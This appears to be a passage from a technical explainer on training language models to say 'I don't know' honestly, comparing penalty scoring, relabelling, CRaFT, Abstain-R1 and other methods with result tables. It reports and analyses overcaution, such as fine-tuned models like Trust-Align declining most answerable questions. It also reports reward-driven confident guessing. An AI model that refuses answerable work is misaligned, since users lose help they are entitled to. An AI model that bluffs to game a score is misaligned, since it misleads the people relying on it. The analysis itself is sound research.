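With $c=0$, the threshold is zero, so any guess that could be right is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such grading leads models to guess confidently instead of admitting uncertainty. With $c=1$, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50 percent, and with $c=3$ only if it is above 75 percent. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right should answer when $c=1$, where it gains 0.2 points on average, and decline when $c=3$, where it would lose 0.6.

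The penalty also creates a training signal for the harder question in the earlier worked example, which gave GRPO none with its 60 percent wrong answers and 40 percent honest non-answers. If wrong answers score −1 and non-answers score 0, the average is −0.6. After GRPO subtracts that average and divides by the standard deviation, a non-answer scores about +1.2 and a wrong answer about −0.8, so training makes non-answers more common. Wei and colleagues used this scoring, with $c=1$, in the version of *TruthRL* that kept abstaining.

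A correctness filter only keeps or drops replies, so it can't subtract points. But a developer can build the same threshold into the training data. If the model's pass rate on a question is above $c/(1+c)$, the training example gives the correct answer. Otherwise, it gives "I don't know".

### Relabelling failures instead of discarding them

This is the idea behind refusal-aware instruction tuning, where "refusal" means an honest non-answer, not a safety refusal. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure.

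1. Have the model answer every training question, once or several times.
2. Compare the replies with the reference answer and work out the share that are correct.
3. If the share reaches a chosen threshold, keep the question with its correct answer.
4. If it doesn't, keep the question but replace the answer with "I don't know".
5. Fine-tune the original model on both groups.

Suppose a model solves 600 of 1,000 questions. The correctness filter produces 600 examples, all with definite answers. Relabelling produces 1,000 examples, 400 of them non-answers. On the harder question, training on "I don't know" changes the scores for correct answers, wrong answers and non-answers in proportion to $(0,-0.6,0.6)$. The filter left all three scores unchanged, and rationalization lowered the score for non-answers.

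Nobody has to identify the unanswerable questions in advance. If the key gives 30 for the question about Maria's pencils and the model almost never replies "30", the question falls below the threshold and still gets the right label. But the label is less informative than a reply that names the missing fact, and it is the same for a question with no answer as for one the model hasn't learned to solve.

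Relabelling with a threshold also handles lucky guesses better. Ten blind guesses at a five-option question usually include at least one correct answer, which is enough to pass the ordinary filter. A threshold of one half requires at least five correct answers, and the chance of that is only about 3 percent. Drawing more samples makes blind guessing even less likely to pass the threshold but more likely to pass the ordinary filter.

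Some changes described earlier don't keep honest non-answers in the training data. EpiCaR's self-evaluation task keeps wrong answers in the data but adds no non-answers. Telling a model to derive a solution before stating the answer protects its reasoning but doesn't teach it to decline to answer.

### Similar questions with opposite labels

Relabelling often makes a model decline questions it could have answered. Zhu and colleagues cite a drop in accuracy from 45.05 to 28.57 percent on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 24.65 to 15.93 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

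They attribute this partly to questions that have very similar internal representations in the model but get opposite labels. In their example, the model answers "Chicago" both when asked which city has Chicago O'Hare International Airport and when asked about Chicago Rockford International Airport. The first answer is correct, but the second should be Rockford, so the first training example ends in "Chicago" and the second in "I don't know".

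If a model couldn't tell known questions from unknown ones, it could do no better than match the overall frequency of the labels. In the example with 1,000 questions, it would decline every question 40 percent of the time, and so lose 240 of the 600 answers it used to give. This rate depends heavily on the mixture of labels. Zhu and colleagues used four non-answers for every definite answer in their relabelling experiments, and with that mixture the same model would decline 80 percent of the time.

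To measure the problem, they searched for a known question whose representation nearly matched that of each question labelled "I don't know", with a cosine similarity above a set cut-off. Such pairs were common even at a cut-off of 0.97, where 1 means the two representations point in the same direction.

This happens partly because correctness is a yes-or-no match with the answer key, so of two nearly identical questions, one can be marked correct and the other wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore also measure certainty, or how much the model's sampled answers agree, which varies more smoothly between similar questions. They keep the known questions with the highest certainty and relabel the failures with the lowest certainty. This reduces the overlap, but it also tends to leave out questions that the model gets wrong with high certainty, where a non-answer would help users most.

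### Labels that go out of date

Fine-tuning changes which questions a model can answer, but the training labels are based on what it could answer beforehand. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a question about how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United". The model first answers 1, which is wrong, so the label becomes "I don't know". Partway through training, the model would correctly answer 3, but the label still trains it to decline.

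To see how common this is, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, a step they call rehearsal training. Its correctness then rose on 69 percent of the MMLU questions where it had been below 0.5. That figure probably overstates the share of false labels, because they measured correctness on multiple-choice questions as the probability of the right option. A rise from 0.30 to 0.31 would count as an improvement even though the model still would not know the answer.

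Repeated training makes the problem worse because the labels match the model less closely after each round. By generalizing from other questions, the model in the example might learn to solve 100 of its 400 unsolved questions in the first round, 60 in the second and 40 in the third.

| At the start of | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" labels, if never updated | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
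| Of these, questions the model can now solve | 0 | 100 | 160 | 200 |
| "I don't know" labels, if updated every round | 400 | 300 | 240 | 200 |

By the fourth round, half of the old labels would be untrue. The labels might also keep the model from learning that much, since they train it to decline those same questions.

Self-training already draws new samples each round, and these can be used to update the labels. But once the model has learned to decline, it may reply "I don't know" to a question it could solve. That reply doesn't match the answer key, so the question is labelled as unknown and the model is trained to decline it again. Suppose that each round the model wrongly declines 10 percent of the questions still labelled as known, and learns nothing new. The number of questions labelled as known would fall from 600 to 540, then 486, then 437.

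A developer would therefore need to measure knowledge separately from the willingness to answer. Each round could work as follows.

1. Ask the latest model for its best guess on every question, with a prompt that doesn't allow it to decline.
2. Sample several guesses and calculate the share that are correct.
3. Update the labels in both directions, since the model may also have forgotten some answers.
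4. Retrain on the new mixture, then check on separate questions whether the model declines more than it should.

Even then, the labels would lag one round behind, because they describe the model that produced the samples, not the one trained on them. Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, is designed to account for this change in advance. It runs the rehearsal training on a copy of the model, measures correctness again, relabels only the failures on which correctness fell, and discards the other failures. It then applies the certainty selection and fine-tunes the original model once.

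### Does relabelling teach the model which questions to decline?

Zhu and colleagues score each trained model in a way that separates good judgement from indiscriminate declining. If $P_c$ and $P_w$ are the percentages of correct and wrong answers after training, and $P_c^0$ and $P_w^0$ are the percentages before it, the score is

$$P_c-P_w\,\frac{P_c^0}{P_w^0}.$$

A model that declines at random loses correct and wrong answers in the same proportion, so it scores zero. This method of scoring is the earlier rule with $c=P_c^0/P_w^0$. If the model originally answered everything, the threshold $c/(1+c)$ equals its original accuracy, so answering a question raises its expected score only if its probability of being correct on that question is higher than that accuracy.

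The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The MMLU models were trained on other MMLU questions. The models tested on Natural Questions were trained only on TriviaQA.

| Test and method | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, before training | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| MMLU, prompt allowing "I don't know" | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 15.6 |
| MMLU, relabelling | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 20.4 |
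| MMLU, CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 34.0 |
| Natural Questions, before training | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Natural Questions, prompt allowing "I don't know" | 31.1% | 38.6% | 30.3% | 5.0 |
| Natural Questions, relabelling | 17.2% | 25.6% | 57.2% | −0.1 |
| Natural Questions, CRaFT | 19.0% | 27.5% | 53.5% | 0.4 |

On MMLU, the model learned something useful about when to decline. It was right on 67 percent of the questions it answered before training, 75 percent after relabelling and 85 percent after CRaFT. On Natural Questions, it declined more than half the questions after relabelling but was right on 40 percent of the rest, the same as before training, so it chose which questions to decline no better than at random. Adding a sentence to the prompt worked better on Natural Questions than either kind of training.

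The older Llama-2-7B-Chat transferred somewhat better, scoring 4.7 with relabelling and 6.5 with CRaFT on Natural Questions. Relabelling still did no better than the prompt, which scored 4.8. Good results on questions similar to the training questions are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a general ability to recognize questions it cannot answer.

### Rewarding non-answers to unanswerable questions

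In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones sharply raised abstention in three of the four models. *Abstain-R1* also rewards the model for explaining why it can't answer. It first fine-tunes Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 4,600 examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, and then trains it with GRPO on a mixture in which about 30 percent of the questions are unanswerable. The table lists the rewards, except for a point given for correct formatting.

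| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with a correct explanation of the problem | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without one | −1 | 0.3 |

A small language model judges the explanation by comparing it with a reference. For the pencil question, "I don't know" alone would score 0.3, and explaining that the question omits the pack size would add the other 0.7.

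Suppose the model thinks there is a probability $u$ that a question is unanswerable, and has a chance $p$ of solving it if it is answerable. If a non-answer to an unanswerable question would earn $s$, declining pays better than answering when

$$\frac{u}{1-u}>\frac{1+p}{s}.$$

If the model doesn't know how to solve the question ($p=0$), it should decline when $u$ is above 50 percent if it can explain the fault, but only when $u$ is above 77 percent if it can't. The reward therefore favours models that find the missing fact over models that only suspect a fault.

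Abstain-R1 rewards non-answers to unanswerable questions but discourages honest non-answers to answerable questions that the model can't solve. On those questions, "I don't know" loses a point and a wrong answer loses nothing, so guessing always scores better. In a self-training loop, many of the missing questions have answers that the model doesn't know, so Abstain-R1's reward would keep only some of the non-answers a user might want.

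The main test was Abstain-Test, a set of about 2,900 questions that the developers built for the purpose.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Full method, but no penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |

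The model trained without unanswerable questions almost never declined to answer, although it got about a third of the answerable questions wrong. This agrees with the results in *The Hallucination Tax*. The full method restored non-answers, but its accuracy was about ten points lower than the first model's.

The full method chose which questions to decline better than chance, but about half of its extra non-answers replaced answers that would have been right. It declined about 20 percentage points more of the answerable questions than the comparison model did, and gave 10.3 points fewer correct answers and 9.6 points fewer wrong ones. We estimate that if the comparison model had declined that many more questions at random, it would have given about 13.5 points fewer correct answers and 6.4 points fewer wrong ones.

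Removing the penalty for declining answerable questions raised correct abstention by 14 points and lowered accuracy by 11. Halving the penalty left accuracy nearly the same as with the full penalty and slightly reduced correct abstention, so the effects don't vary smoothly with the size of the penalty.

Several other results limit what we can credit to the reward. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the untrained model's rate of declining unanswerable questions from 9.4 to 59.2 percent, with 50.4 percent accuracy. Reinforcement learning without the initial fine-tuning produced non-answers to 65.1 percent of the unanswerable questions, but it gave correct explanations for only 8.5 percent, while the full method did so for 55.1 percent. Abstain-Test draws on the same collection of datasets as the fine-tuning examples. Correct abstention rose by only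 10 points on Abstain-QA and 9 on SelfAware, two tests the model had not trained for, though it started at 82 percent on SelfAware and had little room to rise.

### Letting a non-answer compete with the drafts

A long reply can be partly right, so a single choice between answering and declining may be too coarse. In *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, Piché, Milios and colleagues (2025) trained models to write short biographies and accounts of historical events, and to say less, or nothing, when they knew little.

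They split each draft into separate factual claims. A true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses $\lambda$ points, where the developer chooses a target accuracy $\rho^*$ and sets

$$\lambda=\frac{\rho^*}{1-\rho^*}.$$

This reverses the earlier threshold, so a draft scores above zero only if its accuracy exceeds the target. An honest non-answer scores zero.

The training data comes from a search that needs no answer key.

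1. The model writes several drafts on a topic.
2. It estimates the probability that each claim is true from how well the claim agrees with its other drafts.
3. It puts the claims with a probability above the target into a new prompt and writes further drafts.
4. After several repetitions, the method adds a standard non-answer to the collection and ranks everything by expected score.
5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the best reply, or trains it to prefer the best reply over the worst.

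Suppose the target is 80 percent, so $\lambda=4$. A draft with ten claims, each 90 percent likely to be true, scores $10\times(0.9-0.4)=5$ and beats a longer draft with 20 claims at 75 percent, which scores −5. For an obscure person, the best draft might have five claims at 60 percent and also score −5, so the non-answer, which scores 0, beats it. If the developer lowers the target to 50 percent, $\lambda$ falls to 1. The 20-claim draft then scores 10 and beats the ten-claim draft, which scores 8, and the draft about the obscure person scores 1 and beats the non-answer.

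The non-answer is always among the candidates, even if the model would never have written one itself. This keeps non-answers from disappearing for good once the model stops producing them, as they do with filters that can select only from the model's own samples.

Piché and colleagues tested this with 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Mistral models, using more than 8,000 topics for each of the two tasks. They report fewer false claims on both familiar and unfamiliar topics. The trained Llama-2 model made more claims than the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 and was at least as accurate. A larger model with access to Wikipedia checked the claims, so these results do not depend on the trained model's own estimates.

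If the model repeats the same false claim in every draft, the claim gets a high probability and enters the next prompt, which affects the training data. Agreement among samples can mislead here, as it does in majority voting.

### Deleting examples compared with rewriting them

Relabelling changes what the model learns from a failed question, while the correctness filter removes the question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of change directly, but in ordinary fine-tuning rather than a self-training loop.

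They began by estimating which training examples most affected abstention in four models of one to seven billion parameters. Their tool was the influence function, which predicts how a small increase in one example's weight would change some measure of the trained model's behaviour. For an example $z$ with training loss $L(z)$, the influence is

$$I(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z),$$

where $f$ measures how likely the model is to give suitable non-answers to 300 held-out questions, and $H$ describes the curvature of the overall training loss. A positive value predicts that more weight on the example would increase abstention.

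Luo and colleagues selected 2.5 percent of the training set from each end of this ranking. In separate runs, they deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the replies as non-answers. One example predicted to reduce abstention was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know". The original reply confidently compared the pieces, and they replaced it with a non-answer.

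Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes changing abstention in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Rewriting the same examples raised abstention in all four models. The table compares the original training data with data in which the examples predicted to reduce abstention were rewritten. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, and precision is the share of its non-answers that were appropriate.

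| Model | Recall, original | Recall, rewritten | Precision, original | Precision, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 49% | 66% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 63% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 49% | 73% | 72% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 63% | 77% | 68% |

Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen examples raised recall by at most about five points, so it matters which examples a developer rewrites. The result suggests that discarding bad answers is a poor way to encourage non-answers, and that rewriting a few well-chosen examples can work much better.

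Precision fell in every model. Judging by the averages, for every 100 unanswerable questions, OLMo2-7B gave roughly 16 more appropriate non-answers and about 16 more unnecessary ones. The gains were concentrated on questions with no known answer or a false premise, the two kinds Luo and colleagues had mainly used to choose the examples. Performance improved much less on questions with missing context, like the one about the pencils.

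### The cost of declining too often

The clearest example of a model declining too often is Trust-Align 3B in *DeclineCraft*, which had a high rate of correct abstention but attempted fewer than half of the answerable questions.

The DeclineCraft benchmark has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable ones are about features that appeared on the game's wiki after the retrieved documents were collected, such as how much protection copper horse armor gives. Trust-Align was trained to answer only from retrieved documents, whereas DeclineCraft also lets models use their own knowledge. This difference can explain only a little of the over-abstention, because retrieval found the relevant passage for 91 percent of the answerable questions.

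Trust-Align did much better than random declining would have. It raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 35.7 to 89.3 percent. To reach that rate by declining at random, the original model would have had to decline five of every six questions it had attempted, so it would have attempted at most 17 percent of the answerable ones. The fine-tuned model attempted 43.6 percent of them, so it could to some extent tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

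The fine-tuned model was less good at choosing which answerable questions to attempt. It correctly answered 22.7 percent of all answerable questions, or about 52 percent of those it attempted. The original model correctly answered 49.1 percent of all answerable questions, so it must have been right on at least that share of its attempts. Fine-tuning therefore raised accuracy on attempted questions by at most three points, while reducing the number of correct answers by more than half.

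Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Over the 1,000 questions, the fine-tuned model gave about 159 correct answers and 178 wrong or unsupported ones, counting partly correct answers as fractions. The original gave about 344 correct answers and, if it attempted every answerable question, about 549 wrong or unsupported ones. With no penalty, the original is clearly better. With a penalty of $c=1$, the original scores −205 and the fine-tuned model scores −19. But a model that declined every question would score zero, which is higher than both, so a good score under a penalty doesn't by itself mean a model is useful.

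DeclineCraft compared three models fine-tuned to abstain, including Abstain-R1, with 40 configurations of other models. It concludes that fine-tuning moved the three along the existing trade-off between declining and answering without improving it. Some general models balanced the two much better. Gemma 4 31B, for example, declined 83.3 percent of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7 percent of the answerable ones. Gemma is about ten times the size of Trust-Align 3B, so the comparison doesn't show that the training method was at fault, although size had no significant association with correct abstention across the open models tested.

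Giving models retrieved documents improved both sides of this trade-off. Average correct abstention rose from 17.1 to 56.4 percent, and the share of answerable questions they attempted rose from 90.6 to 97.3 percent. Better evidence made it easier to tell which questions the models could answer. But then letting them request more documents lowered correct abstention to 46.4 percent and barely changed accuracy.

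Together with the MMLU results, this suggests that training can improve a model's judgement on questions similar to its training data, but that on other questions much of the gain in abstention comes from declining more questions of every kind. A developer can check this by reporting accuracy on attempted questions alongside the abstention rate, and comparing both with the results of declining questions at random.

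### Tests over several rounds

Most of these methods have been tested with a single round of data construction. Zhu and colleagues set their labels once. Piché and colleagues repeat search steps to produce the training data, but these steps are not rounds of retraining. Luo and colleagues tracked abstention throughout training, but used a fixed set of rewritten examples.

The closest tests of repeated rounds are EpiCaR and the collaborative training by Eisenstein and colleagues, which each ran three. EpiCaR preserves a model's ability to judge its answers, and the collaborative method preserves hedged guesses, so neither measures whether plain non-answers survive. None of these experiments updated "I don't know" labels in every round of a filtered loop, though others may have.

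Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because it scores new replies throughout training. A label that records what the model doesn't know can go out of date as the model learns. In *TruthRL*, the reward always depends on whether the current model's reply is correct, so there is no old label to correct. Abstain-R1's labels stay valid because a question with a missing fact is unanswerable however much the model learns.

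Even correct labels may lose their effect with longer training. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the examples predicted to increase abstention, the models often abstained much more at first, but this gain shrank as training continued on the same data.
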